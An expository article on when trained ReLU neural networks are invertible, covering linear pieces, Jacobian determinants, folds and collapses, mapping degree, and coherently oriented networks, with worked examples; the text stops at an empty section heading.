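# Invertibility of trained ReLU networks on a region, and what non-invertibility means for recovering inputs

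## What does it mean for a ReLU network to be invertible on a region?

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. The network is invertible if its output determines its input, so that no two different inputs give the same output. Many networks are not invertible because they apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, between layers. ReLU(t) = max(0, t) sends every negative number to zero. Some alternatives are one-to-one, including tanh and the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) points out that a layer using either of them is one-to-one whenever its weight matrix is.

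Invertibility matters when someone wants to infer an input from an output. In a generative model, a network turns a short code into an image, and inferring the code from the image makes sense only if a single code produces it. In classification, the worry is that two inputs with different meanings to a human end up in the same category. Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023) call this excessive invariance in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*.

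### Layers, active neurons and linear pieces

A layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a weight matrix W, adds a list of biases b, and applies ReLU to each entry of the result. Each entry belongs to one neuron. The final layer usually omits the ReLU. With two hidden layers, the whole network is

f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

A neuron is active at an input x if the number entering its ReLU is positive, and inactive otherwise. An active neuron outputs that number unchanged, and an inactive neuron outputs zero. The network is therefore an affine function (a linear map plus a constant) on any set of inputs that share the same active neurons.

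Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, set this out formally for networks without biases. They record which neurons are active at x as a string of ones and zeros, called the activation pattern, and observe that the inputs with a given pattern form a convex set. In the first layer, the state of each neuron depends only on which side of a hyperplane x lies. When those states are fixed, the inputs to the second layer are linear in x, so each second-layer neuron adds another hyperplane. The same reasoning applies to every later hidden layer. Biases shift the hyperplanes away from the origin, but the argument still holds. A linear piece is a full-dimensional set of inputs that share an activation pattern, and a network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N linear pieces.

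To find the matrix of a piece, write the pattern of each layer as a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. Multiplying a weight matrix by D sets its inactive rows to zero. For the network above, the product is

J = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁,

and on the piece f(x) = Jx + c for some constant vector c. The matrix J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives. It is constant on each piece and undefined on the borders between pieces, where one affine map gives way to another. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, used the same product to study trained networks, and noted that backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients during training, yields J at any chosen input.

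### A network with one input and one output

A very small network already shows most of what can happen:

f(x) = −ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1).

The network has three hidden neurons with input weights −1, 1 and 1, biases 0, 0 and −1, and output weights −1, −1 and 2. Three neurons allow eight activation patterns, but only three of these occur on an interval. On each interval the Jacobian is a single number, the slope, which equals the sum of input weight times output weight over the active neurons.

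| Inputs | Active neurons | Slope | f(x) | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | ReLU(−x) | (−1)(−1) = 1 | x | all below 0 |
| 0 < x < 1 | ReLU(x) | (1)(−1) = −1 | −x | between −1 and 0 |
| x > 1 | ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) | (1)(−1) + (1)(2) = 1 | x − 2 | all above −1 |

The graph of f rises to 0 at x = 0, falls to −1 at x = 1, then rises again. The slope changes sign at 0 and 1, the turning points of f. (With several inputs and the same number of outputs, the determinant of the Jacobian replaces the slope.) Every output strictly between −1 and 0 comes from three inputs, one on each piece. For example, the inputs −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 all give the output −0.5.

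Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) constructed zigzags of this kind in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. They added ReLUs with alternating signs so that successive segments of the line all map to the same interval of outputs, and they described this as folding the input space. They considered it a strength because a later layer's computation on the shared interval applies to all the folded segments at once, and stacking such layers multiplies the number of segments. But the output no longer determines which segment the input came from, so the input cannot be uniquely recovered.

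### Injective everywhere, on a region, or at one output

A ReLU network is invertible on a region if it is injective (one-to-one) on that region, meaning that no two different inputs in the region have exactly the same output. A pair of different inputs with exactly the same output is a collision. The inverse is defined only on the outputs that the region produces, which need not include every possible output. The preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it.

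These definitions support three separate questions about the same network, and the small example answers each of them differently.

- **Is the network injective everywhere?** The function f is not, since −0.5 and 0.5 collide.
- **Is it injective on a given region?** On an interval, f is injective exactly when no turning point lies in the interior. It passes on [0, 1] and on [1, 100]. It fails on every interval around 0, however short, because −ε and ε both give the output −ε whenever ε is between 0 and 1.
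- **Does one particular output have a single preimage?** The output 1 comes only from x = 3. The output 0 comes from both 0 and 2.

An answer to one of these questions may not settle the others. Because f is injective on [0, 1], the output −0.5 has only one preimage in that interval, but it has two more outside it. The output 1 has a unique preimage even though f is not injective overall. Cui and colleagues turn the regional and single-output questions into two distances from a chosen input: the distance within which f stays injective, and the distance to the nearest other input with the same output. For the input 0.5, the first distance is 0.5, because f has turning points at 0 and 1, and the second is 1.

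For most applications, the useful question is whether a network is invertible on a particular region. The brightness values of a greyscale image lie between 0 and 1, so Cui and colleagues see no need to consider inputs outside that range. A network can also be invertible on one region and far from invertible elsewhere. Puthawala and colleagues give the simplest example, ReLU applied to each coordinate of x, which changes nothing where all coordinates are positive and erases information everywhere else.

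*Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) describes a less obvious case with two inputs and three neurons. The weight vectors have length 1 and point in directions 120 degrees apart, and each neuron has a bias of 1/2. Inside the unit disc at least two neurons are always active, and two active neurons with independent weights are enough to recover both input coordinates. Far from the origin there are wedges where only one neuron is active, so a whole segment of inputs shares one output. The layer is therefore injective on the disc but not on the whole plane.

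The biases are essential to that example. A network without biases satisfies f(λx) = λf(x) for every λ ≥ 0, as Finkel and colleagues note. If two different inputs x and y have the same output, then so do λx and λy, and a small enough λ > 0 puts both in any given ball around the origin. So if a network without biases is injective on any ball around the origin, it is injective everywhere.

Collisions arise in two ways. Two inputs on the same piece collide if their difference lies in the null space of J, the set of directions v with Jv = 0. Every input in the interior of that piece then lies on a line segment of inputs with the same output. Two inputs on different pieces can collide even when both pieces have invertible matrices, as happens in f, where no slope is zero. Ruling out nonzero null vectors is therefore necessary but not sufficient for injectivity on an open region. In many common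 networks, however, such vectors cannot be ruled out.

### Counting dimensions

Suppose a network has n inputs and m outputs, with m smaller than n. On every piece, the Jacobian J is an m × n matrix, so its rank is at most m and its null space has dimension at least n − m. Take any open region of input space. The borders between pieces have no volume, so the region contains a point x in the interior of some piece. Choose a nonzero v in the null space of J on that piece. For small enough nonzero t, the input x + tv stays inside both the region and the piece, and it has the same output as x. The network is therefore not injective on any open region.

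Brouwer's theorem on invariance of domain implies that no continuous function maps an open set in n dimensions one-to-one into a space of fewer dimensions, so this limitation is not specific to ReLU. The proof for a ReLU network is more concrete because it identifies distinct inputs that produce the same output.

A hidden layer narrower than the input has the same effect, even if later layers widen again. The rank of a product of matrices cannot exceed the rank of any factor, so a hidden layer of k neurons caps the rank of J at k on every piece. The number of active neurons gives a tighter cap, since the inactive rows are zero. Later layers cannot repair the loss, because a collision in one layer propagates through all the layers after it, as Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) remark in *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets*. *Deep ReLU networks* (2024) states the same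 fact as a requirement that a network can be injective only if the map from the input to each layer is injective.

The requirement applies to initial stretches of the network, not to each layer taken alone. In the example f, the first two hidden neurons hold ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x), and subtracting the first from the second gives x, so the hidden layer loses no information about the input. The output layer maps three numbers to one and has a two-dimensional null space, so it is not injective on its own. But f is still injective on [0, 1] because the hidden values trace a bent line through three-dimensional space, and no two points on that line differ by a vector in the output layer's null space. Analysing a network layer by layer therefore requires tracking which values each layer can receive, a complication that Behrmann and colleagues also flag.

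Image classifiers usually have far fewer outputs than inputs, so they are not invertible on any linear piece. Behrmann and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Its hidden layers had 3,500 and 784 neurons, so neither was narrower than the input, but it ended in 10 class scores. On every linear piece, at least 774 independent directions therefore leave all ten scores unchanged. In another of their networks, the first layer had only 100 neurons, which leaves at least 684 such directions for that layer. They altered an image of a 3 into images resembling a 6 and a 4 while all 100 first-layer values stayed the same. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) observes that a network cannot distinguish inputs that differ only along a null space, and flags unusual data by measuring how much of an input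 falls there.

A network that narrows is therefore not invertible on any open region, whatever its weights. Invertibility depends on the weights only when there are at least as many outputs as inputs and every hidden layer is wide enough. Among these networks, collisions are hardest to avoid when inputs and outputs are equal in number, and extra outputs make them easier to avoid. Puthawala and colleagues proved that an injective network can approximate any given network from n inputs to 2n + 1 outputs, so a slight change to the function can remove its collisions. With equal dimensions, a slight change is not always enough, because any continuous function close enough to f still rises, falls and rises again, and so still has collisions. Equal dimensions are also natural in practice, since a network that predicts the next state of a physical system from the current one has as many outputs as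 inputs. Cui and colleagues state their problems for this case, although their method does not require it.

### Thin sets of data

The dimension argument concerns open regions, which contain every small variation of each of their points. Real data may occupy a much thinner set, such as a curved surface of low dimension or a finite list of images, and injectivity on a thin set is a weaker requirement. For example, the map (x₁, x₂) ↦ x₁ is injective on the horizontal axis but not on any open region of the plane. Similarly, a linear map from 784 numbers to 10, with weights drawn from a normal distribution, has a null space of dimension at least 774. It still gives distinct outputs to any finite set of distinct images fixed beforehand, with probability one, because two images share an output only if their difference lies in the null space.

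When the inputs are discrete, counting can show that collisions exist, without linear algebra. Benedetti and colleagues study layers whose inputs and outputs are all strings of −1 and 1. They exclude continuous inputs because the null space of the weight matrix would make collisions trivial to find. With n input signs and m < n output signs, there are 2^n inputs and only 2^m possible outputs, so collisions must exist, but finding one can be hard for some activation functions. With discrete inputs but real-valued outputs, the counting argument no longer applies, and a network with far fewer outputs than inputs may be injective on every image it will ever receive. How much that helps someone recover an image depends on how close together the outputs are and on what is known about the data.

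## What happens at a turning point, where the Jacobian determinant vanishes or changes sign?

The output of a one-input network reverses direction where its slope changes sign. With n inputs and n outputs, the determinant of the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. The determinant's absolute value is the factor by which the network scales small volumes, and the determinant is negative where the network reverses orientation, as a mirror does.

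### Smooth maps

The basic result for smooth maps is the inverse function theorem. Suppose F maps an open set in n dimensions into n dimensions and its Jacobian varies continuously. If the Jacobian determinant is nonzero at a point p, then F is one-to-one on some ball around p, with a differentiable inverse. This is because F is so close to an invertible linear map near p that it cannot send two different inputs to the same output.

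The theorem guarantees only local invertibility. The map (x, y) ↦ (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) has determinant e²ˣ, which is never zero, yet adding 2π to y leaves the output unchanged. Cui and colleagues write that a determinant with no zeros guarantees global invertibility. This is true in one dimension, but the map above is a counterexample in two.

A smooth map can fail to be one-to-one near a point only if the determinant is zero there. In *A route to computational chaos revisited*, Frouzakis, Kevrekidis and Peckham (2018) call the set of points where the determinant is zero J0, and its image J1. They describe one map of the plane as folding a sheet of paper along J0, left side onto right, then rotating it by roughly 90 degrees so that J0 lands on J1.

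A zero determinant does not always produce a fold. The function x³ has slope 3x², which is zero at x = 0, but it is still strictly increasing and so one-to-one. Its inverse, the cube root, is unstable at 0 because it is infinitely steep there, and an output error of 0.001 becomes an input error of 0.1. The function x² also has slope zero at 0, but its slope changes sign there, so x and −x have the same output. *Complex patterns on the plane* describes the curve along which a smooth map folds as only a subset of the points with zero determinant.

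For maps of the plane, Whitney showed in 1955 that the points of J0 are typically folds, except for isolated points that are cusps. *Functions from R² to R²* (Saldanha and Tomei, 2018) explains that, after smooth changes of coordinates, the map looks like (x, y²) near a fold point and like (x, y³ − xy) near a cusp. An output near the image of a fold point has zero, one or two preimages nearby. An output near the image of a cusp has one, two or three.

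### Why a ReLU network needs another definition

To find J0, the set where the Jacobian determinant is zero, on a computer, Saldanha and Tomei look for two inputs whose determinants have opposite signs. The determinant of a smooth map varies continuously, so it must be zero somewhere on the segment between them. This reasoning fails for ReLU networks because the determinant can jump from negative to positive without being zero. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has slope −1 for x < 0 and slope 1 for x > 0, but has slope 0 nowhere.

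However, the jump in the Jacobian has a simple form. Suppose that neuron i of the first layer switches on at a border in a network with Jacobian J = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. One diagonal entry of D₁ changes from 0 to 1, which adds to J the rank-one product of column i of W₃D₂W₂ and row i of W₁. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) likewise states that the linear functions on two adjacent pieces differ by the term that the switching neuron contributes.

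Even when several neurons switch at the same border, as both do in ReLU(ReLU(x)) at x = 0, the jump in the Jacobian has rank at most one. *Detecting invariant expanding cones for generating word sets to identify chaos* (Simpson, 2020) derives this from continuity alone. The Jacobians on the two sides must agree in every direction along the border, so they can differ in only one other direction.

Cui and colleagues adapt J0 to such maps by looking at signs in the neighbourhood of a point. By their definition, p belongs to J0 if every neighbourhood of p, however small, contains two different points p₁ and p₂ with

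det J(p₁) · det J(p₂) ≤ 0.

For a smooth map, this gives the same set as before. For a ReLU network, J0 contains every piece whose determinant is zero, together with its edges, and every border between pieces whose determinants have opposite signs. A border between two pieces with positive determinants is not in J0, even though the Jacobian jumps there.

### Two linear pieces that share a border

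Near a typical border point only two pieces meet. Taking that point as the origin, and measuring outputs from its image, removes the constants and leaves two matrices A and B. Let v be a vector perpendicular to the border, so that the border is the hyperplane vᵀx = 0. The map is

L(x) = Ax where vᵀx ≥ 0, and L(x) = Bx where vᵀx ≤ 0.

If A and B are both invertible, then L is one-to-one exactly when det A and det B have the same sign. Poggiolini and Spadini (2011) prove this in *Local Inversion of Planar Maps with Nice Nondifferentiability Structure*. Although the title refers to planar maps, this result holds in any dimension.

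The proof relies on the matrix C = A⁻¹B. If y is an input on the B side, then Cy is the only point that A sends to the output By. So y has the same output as an input on the A side exactly when Cy lies on the A side.

Since A and B agree on the border, C leaves every vector in the border unchanged. Take n − 1 basis vectors from the border and add v as the last one. In this basis the first n − 1 columns of C are those of the identity matrix, and det C is the bottom entry of the last column. Call that entry γ. Then

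γ = det B / det A, and vᵀCy = γ vᵀy for every y.

In words, C multiplies the signed distance from the border by γ.

If the determinants have the same sign, γ is positive. For any y strictly on the B side, Cy is also on the B side, so no input on the A side has the same output as y. Since each matrix is also one-to-one on its own side, L is one-to-one. If the determinants have opposite signs, γ is negative, and C maps every y strictly on the B side to a point on the A side. Every input off the border then shares its output with exactly one input on the other side.

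The same calculation determines where the two half-spaces go. A maps the border to a hyperplane in output space, and the two sides of the border to the two sides of that hyperplane. A point y on the B side has output By = A(Cy). If γ is negative, Cy is on the A side, so both half-spaces land on the same side of the hyperplane and nothing lands on the other. If γ is positive, they land on opposite sides and together fill the output space.

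Ghosh, McLachlan and Simpson (2023), in *Robust chaos in orientation-reversing and non-invertible two-dimensional piecewise-linear maps*, study planar maps that send (x, y) to (τx + y + 1, −δx), with one pair of values τ and δ for x ≤ 0 and another for x ≥ 0. The determinant on each side is δ. *Transition from mode-locked periodic orbit to chaos* (2008) works through the case δ = −0.3 on the left and δ = 1.4 on the right. The second output coordinate is then 0.3x on the left and −1.4x on the right, so it is never positive. An output whose second coordinate is −0.42 comes from two inputs, one with x = −1.4 and one with x = 0.3, and the first output coordinate fixes y for each. The inputs' distances from the border x = 0 are in the ratio 1.4 to 0.3, the inverse of the ratio of the determinants' sizes on their respective sides.

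Because A and B differ by a rank-one matrix, the determinant of (1 − t)B + tA is a linear function of t, going from det B at t = 0 to det A at t = 1. If these have opposite signs, some matrix between B and A has determinant zero, but the Jacobian jumps from B to A without passing through it. Smoothing the kink restores the zero. For example, the smooth function √(x² + ε), which is close to |x| for small ε > 0, has slope 0 at x = 0.

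An input close to the border point has a partner that is also close to that point, so shrinking the region does not remove the collisions. More generally, Poggiolini and Spadini prove that if finitely many linear pieces meet at a point and form an invertible map, all their determinants have the same nonzero sign. A ReLU network is therefore not one-to-one on any ball around a point of J0. It cannot have a turning point like that of x³, where the derivative vanishes but the map is still invertible.

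*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) uses the sign condition in training. Its networks are recurrent, meaning they repeatedly update their own state, and they model physical processes in which each state usually has only one possible predecessor. A penalty computed on a small sample of linear pieces encourages the determinants to have the same sign. Matching signs ensure local invertibility where two pieces meet, but not always where many pieces meet.

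### Fold, collapse and harmless kink

Three maps of the plane show what can happen at a border, here the line x = 0. The map (|x|, y) folds the plane, (ReLU(x), y) collapses half of it, and (x + 0.5|x|, y) has a kink but stays invertible. A small ReLU network can compute each map, since y = ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y).

| Map | Determinant for x < 0 | Determinant for x > 0 | J0 | Inputs with output (a, b) |
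|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | −1 | 1 | the line x = 0 | (−a, b) and (a, b) if a > 0; only (0, b) if a = 0; none if a < 0 |
| Collapse | 0 | 1 | the half-plane x ≤ 0 | only (a, b) if a > 0; every (x, b) with x ≤ 0 if a = 0; none if a < 0 |
| Kink | 0.5 | 1.5 | empty | only (2a, b) if a < 0; only (2a/3, b) if a ≥ 0 |

Up to a scale factor, all three behaviours appear in the family (x + c|x|, y) with c ≥ 0. The determinant is 1 − c on the left half-plane and 1 + c on the right. The map is invertible for c < 1, collapses the left half-plane at c = 1, and folds for c > 1. Because the collapse occurs only at c = 1, any change in c, however small, removes it.

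Collapses in ReLU networks are usually much harder to remove, because the determinant is zero on any piece where a layer has fewer than n active neurons, whatever those neurons' weights. Puthawala and colleagues draw an example with two inputs and three neurons, in which the plane divides into six wedges. The layer is one-to-one on three of them and flattens each of the other three onto a coordinate axis.

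The word "fold" also has a looser meaning in work on neural networks. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, measure folding by walking along a straight line and counting how many neurons differ from their starting state. They register folding when this count falls, and they show that it can fall only in networks with at least two hidden layers. Their measure does not test for invertibility. The map (|x|, y) folds the plane, but it needs only one hidden layer, so the measure does not register it. The function x + 0.1 ReLU(1 − |x|) is strictly increasing, and so invertible, but the measure registers a fold because the outer neuron switches on at x = −1 and off again at x = 1, which makes the count fall.

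### How preimages appear and disappear in pairs

The one-input network f(x) = −ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) shows how a fold changes the number of preimages. Its turning points, x = 0 and x = 1, have the outputs 0 and −1, which make up J1. The output −1.2 comes only from the input −1.2. When the output rises to −1, a second input appears at the turning point x = 1. Above −1 this input splits in two, so the output −0.9 comes from −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. The two new inputs move apart as the output rises, and at −0.1 the three inputs are −0.1, 0.1 and 1.9. The first two merge at x = 0 when the output reaches 0. Above 0 only the third remains, so the output 0.2 comes only from 2.2.

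The input that remains is different from the one present at the start. This matters for continuation methods, which find a preimage by following a known one as the output gradually changes. Kaminski, Monteiro and Tomei (2023) point out in *Using the critical set to induce bifurcations* that such a method stops at a fold. If it starts at x = −1.2 and the output increases, it stops at x = 0, although larger outputs have a preimage. Cui and colleagues saw pairs of preimages appear and merge in the same way in a network trained to imitate a chemical oscillator.

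Preimages appear and disappear in pairs because the sum of their signs stays fixed. A preimage has sign +1 if its determinant is positive and −1 if it is negative. If outputs grow without bound whenever inputs do, this sum is the same for every output outside J1. For f the sum is always 1. Outputs below −1 or above 0 have one preimage, with sign +1, and those in between have three, with signs +1, −1 and +1. The signs of any new preimages must sum to zero, so the simplest change adds or removes one of each sign. Saldanha and Tomei prove that for typical smooth maps of this kind the number of preimages is finite, stays constant as long as the output does not cross J1, and changes by two when it does.

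Two folds can also act at once. In Kaminski and colleagues' example, (x², y²), the number of preimages drops from four to zero at the edge of the positive quadrant, and the ReLU map (|x|, |y|) does the same. In *Classification of critical sets and their images for quadratic maps* (2015), jumps of four are exceptional cases in which two branches of J0 have the same image.

On a bounded region, a preimage can also enter or leave through the region's edge, and Kaminski and colleagues show that this changes the number of preimages by one. For example, if f is restricted to the interval from −0.3 to 0.8, outputs between −0.8 and −0.3 have one preimage. Outputs between −0.3 and 0 have two, because a second preimage enters at the left endpoint when the output reaches −0.3. The two preimages merge at the fold when the output reaches 0, and outputs above 0 have none.

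If no piece has determinant zero, each piece contains at most one preimage of a given output, so the number of preimages cannot exceed the number of pieces. This limit fails when a piece has determinant zero, because that piece can map infinitely many inputs to the same output. For example, the function x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) equals x below 0, stays at 0 from x = 0 to x = 1, and equals x − 1 after that. Every input from 0 to 1 is therefore a preimage of the output 0, though each nonzero output has only one preimage.

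A collapsed piece has positive volume, so a randomly chosen input can easily land in it, even though the piece's outputs have zero volume in any number of dimensions. If x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 2, for example, ReLU(x) is exactly 0 a third of the time. Folds and collapses also differ in how much extra information is needed to recover the input. For the fold (|x|, y), one bit, the sign of x, is always enough. For the collapse (ReLU(x), y), when the first output coordinate is 0, x could be any number less than or equal to 0, so recovering the input requires the value of x itself.

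## Is a Jacobian determinant of constant sign enough for invertibility?

A continuous piecewise-linear function of one variable is invertible if its slope has the same nonzero sign on every piece, because it then always rises or always falls, so no two inputs share an output. With two or more inputs, a Jacobian determinant of constant nonzero sign is not enough, because a map can wind around a point several times without folding back.

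A ReLU network with the same number of inputs and outputs is coherently oriented if the determinants of its linear pieces are all nonzero and have the same sign. Such a network has no folds or collapsed pieces, so its set of turning points J0 is empty, but it can still have collisions.

### Smooth maps without turning points

The exponential map E(x, y) = (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) has a positive Jacobian determinant everywhere, but it sends different inputs to the same output. As the input moves along the line x = 0 from (0, 0) to (0, 2π), the output goes once around the unit circle and returns to (1, 0), so both endpoints have the same output. E is therefore a counterexample to the statement by Cui and colleagues that an empty J0 guarantees global invertibility. Their certification method does not depend on that statement, because it compares outputs directly.

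A map of n-dimensional space into itself is invertible everywhere if it is one-to-one near every input and its outputs grow without bound whenever its inputs do. E meets the first condition but not the second, since its output approaches (0, 0) as x falls towards −∞. Conditions of this kind go back to Hadamard, and *Inversion of Nonsmooth Maps between Banach spaces* (2017) describes how Pourciau extended them to functions with kinks.

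For polynomial maps, even a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant does not guarantee invertibility. The Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) traces to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, held that every polynomial map with such a determinant has a polynomial inverse. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three inputs and three outputs, and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle.

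### A ReLU network that winds twice

A ReLU network can fail in a way that a smooth map with nonzero determinant cannot, by having collisions arbitrarily close to a single point. Consider

G(x, y) = (|x| − |y|, |x + y| − |x − y|).

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so a network with one hidden layer of eight ReLUs computes G. The lines x = 0, y = 0, x = y and x = −y divide the plane into eight sectors, and G is linear on each. These are the four sectors in the upper half-plane:

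| Sector | G(x, y) | Rows of the Jacobian | Determinant | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < y < x | (x − y, 2y) | (1, −1) and (0, 2) | 2 | first quadrant |
| 0 < x < y | (x − y, 2x) | (1, −1) and (2, 0) | 2 | second quadrant |
| 0 < −x < y | (−x − y, 2x) | (−1, −1) and (2, 0) | 2 | third quadrant |
| 0 < y < −x | (−x − y, −2y) | (−1, −1) and (0, −2) | 2 | fourth quadrant |

Changing the sign of both inputs leaves every absolute value unchanged, so G(−p) = G(p) for every input p. The Jacobian on the opposite sector is therefore −J, and in two dimensions det(−J) = det J. The determinant is 2 on all eight sectors.

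G maps the upper half-plane onto all four quadrants of output space, and maps the lower half-plane onto them again. For example, it sends both (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.3, −0.1) to (0.2, 0.2). Multiplying both inputs by a small enough positive number gives another collision arbitrarily close to the origin, so G is not injective on any ball around the origin. At most two sectors meet near any other input, and their determinants have the same sign, so G is one-to-one near that input by the result for two pieces that share a border.

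Like G, the smooth map that squares a complex number, (x, y) ↦ (x² − y², 2xy), winds twice around the origin. Its Jacobian determinant is 4(x² + y²), which is zero at the origin, so the problem can be detected by checking the determinant there. G has no Jacobian at the origin, and the problem can't be detected from its determinants nearby.

The collisions of G also affect the invertibility radius. The largest ball around an input c on which G is injective has radius equal to the distance from c to the origin, because any larger ball contains a small disc around the origin. Cui and colleagues say the largest ball of invertibility just touches J0, but for G this ball touches the origin instead. J0 is empty for G, so a search for sign changes alone would wrongly give an infinite radius.

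*Solving piecewise linear equations in abs-normal form* (Griewank, Bernt and colleagues, 2017) presents G, with its second coordinate halved, as an instance of its Rosette example. A Rosette map divides the plane into wedges around the origin, sends the edge of each wedge to a chosen direction, and is linear on each wedge. When the input makes one full turn around the origin, the output makes p full turns for some whole number p. If the output always turns the same way as the input, the map is coherently oriented, and it is injective exactly when p = 1. If the output sometimes turns back, the determinants have both signs, but the map still reaches every output as long as p is positive. For G, the edges at 0, 45, 90 degrees and so on go to the directions 0, 90, 180 degrees and so on, so p = 2.

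### Mapping degree

The number p is an example of a mapping degree. In the plane, as an input moves once anticlockwise around a large circle, its output traces a closed curve. The degree at a point y not on this curve is the number of times the curve winds anticlockwise around y, with clockwise turns counted as negative.

This winding number can also be computed from the preimages of y inside the circle. Suppose that each of them lies inside a piece with nonzero determinant. Draw a small loop around each preimage. The region between the small loops and the large circle contains no preimage of y, so the image of the large circle winds around y as often as the images of the small loops do in total. Near a preimage the network is an invertible affine map, so a small loop contributes that preimage's sign, +1 or −1. Thus

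degree = the sum of the signs of det J over all preimages of y inside the circle.

In higher dimensions, a sphere replaces the circle, and the degree counts how many times the sphere's image wraps around y. Radons (2018) proves in *A note on surjectivity of piecewise affine mappings* that if no unbounded piece has determinant zero, the degree over the whole input space is the same for every such output.

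In a coherently oriented network, the signs cannot cancel, so the number of preimages equals the absolute value of the degree. Radons, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) conclude in *An Open Newton Method for Piecewise Smooth Systems* that a piecewise-linear map from n-dimensional space to itself is invertible exactly when it is coherently oriented and has degree 1 or −1.

It remains to rule out collisions at outputs whose preimages lie on borders. A coherently oriented map is open, meaning it sends open sets to open sets. If two different inputs collide, small, non-overlapping balls around them have open images that share a point, so the images share an open set of outputs. Nearly all outputs in that set have preimages only inside pieces, and each of these outputs has at least two preimages, which contradicts a degree of 1 or −1.

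If a map is known to be coherently oriented, counting the preimages of one typical output is therefore enough to determine whether it is invertible on the whole space. For G, the output (0.2, 0.2) has two preimages, both with a positive Jacobian determinant, so the degree is 2 and G is not invertible.

The degree also explains a chain of implications that Griewank and colleagues give for piecewise-linear maps between spaces of equal dimension:

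injective ⇔ bijective ⇒ coherently oriented ⇒ surjective.

A map is surjective if every output has a preimage, and bijective if it is both injective and surjective. An injective map must be coherently oriented, because pieces with determinant zero and folds both produce collisions. A coherently oriented map has nonzero degree, so it reaches every output. An injective map is therefore bijective.

Neither one-way implication can be reversed. G is coherently oriented but not injective, and the one-input function that rises, falls and rises again reaches every output but has slopes of both signs. Radons shows that it is enough for surjectivity that the determinants on the unbounded pieces all have the same nonzero sign. That one-input function's two outer slopes are both 1, so it is surjective whatever its slopes in the middle.

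### When a constant sign is enough on the whole space

For many networks with one hidden layer, coherent orientation does guarantee invertibility. The kinks are linearly independent at a point if the neurons that switch there have linearly independent weight vectors. Griewank and colleagues prove that when the kinks are linearly independent at every point, the network is bijective if and only if it is coherently oriented.

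The Jacobian is J = W₂DW₁, where the diagonal entries of D are 1 for active neurons and 0 for inactive ones. Suppose k neurons switch between active and inactive at a point.

1. Because their weight vectors are independent, all 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive neurons occur on pieces that touch the point. By assumption, all the corresponding determinants have the same sign, say positive.
2. Let one of the k diagonal entries slide from 0 to 1. As with two pieces that share a border, the determinant changes linearly, so it is positive in between as well as at both ends.
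3. Do the same for the other entries in turn. The determinant stays positive for every choice of the k entries between 0 and 1.
4. These choices include every weighted average of the Jacobians around the point. None of the averages is singular, so the network is one-to-one near the point by the convex-region test derived below.
5. Since all the pieces have invertible matrices and there are finitely many of them, outputs grow without bound whenever inputs do. Local invertibility therefore extends to the whole space.

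The first step of this argument fails for G, because four border lines cross at its origin and at most two vectors in a plane can be linearly independent. Of the 16 sign combinations for x, y, x + y and x − y, only eight occur. For example, x cannot be positive when x + y and x − y are both negative. For each of the eight missing combinations, the formula for J gives a determinant of −2.

Changing the biases slightly makes some of these missing combinations appear. Griewank and colleagues replace |x| and |y| with |x + ε| and |y + ε|, and find a negative determinant near the origin for every ε > 0. In G, this shift creates two triangles of area ε² on which the determinant is −2. The constant sign of G's determinant therefore depends on all its borders meeting at one point, and after a slight shift, a sign check detects the failure of invertibility.

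Such a coincidence is rare in one sense, because Griewank and colleagues show that almost all choices of weights and biases give linearly independent kinks. But in a network without biases, all first-layer borders pass through the origin, so linear independence fails whenever the hidden layer has more neurons than the network has inputs. If the biases stay at zero, small changes to the weights of G also preserve its double winding and positive determinants.

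*Homeomorphism Conditions for Coherently Oriented Piecewise Affine Mappings* proves a result that also covers deeper networks. In the plane, it implies that a coherently oriented map is invertible if at most four pieces meet at any point. An invertible linear map sends a wedge narrower than 180 degrees to another such wedge, so the images of four wedges cannot cover the 720 degrees needed to wrap around the point twice. Five wedges are enough if each is 72 degrees wide and the map opens it to 144 degrees.

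In n dimensions, we count the pieces around each face of dimension n − 2, such as an edge in three dimensions. For almost every choice of biases, exactly two neurons switch along such a face, which allows at most four activation patterns around it. So a coherently oriented ReLU network of any depth is invertible on the whole space for almost every choice of biases.

The same article proves that a coherently oriented map is invertible exactly when its recession function is. The recession function is the limit of f(λx)/λ as λ goes to infinity, and it describes the map far from the origin. In a ReLU network, scaling the input by λ and the output by 1/λ has the same effect as dividing every bias by λ, so the recession function is the same network with its biases removed.

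### Why bounded regions are harder

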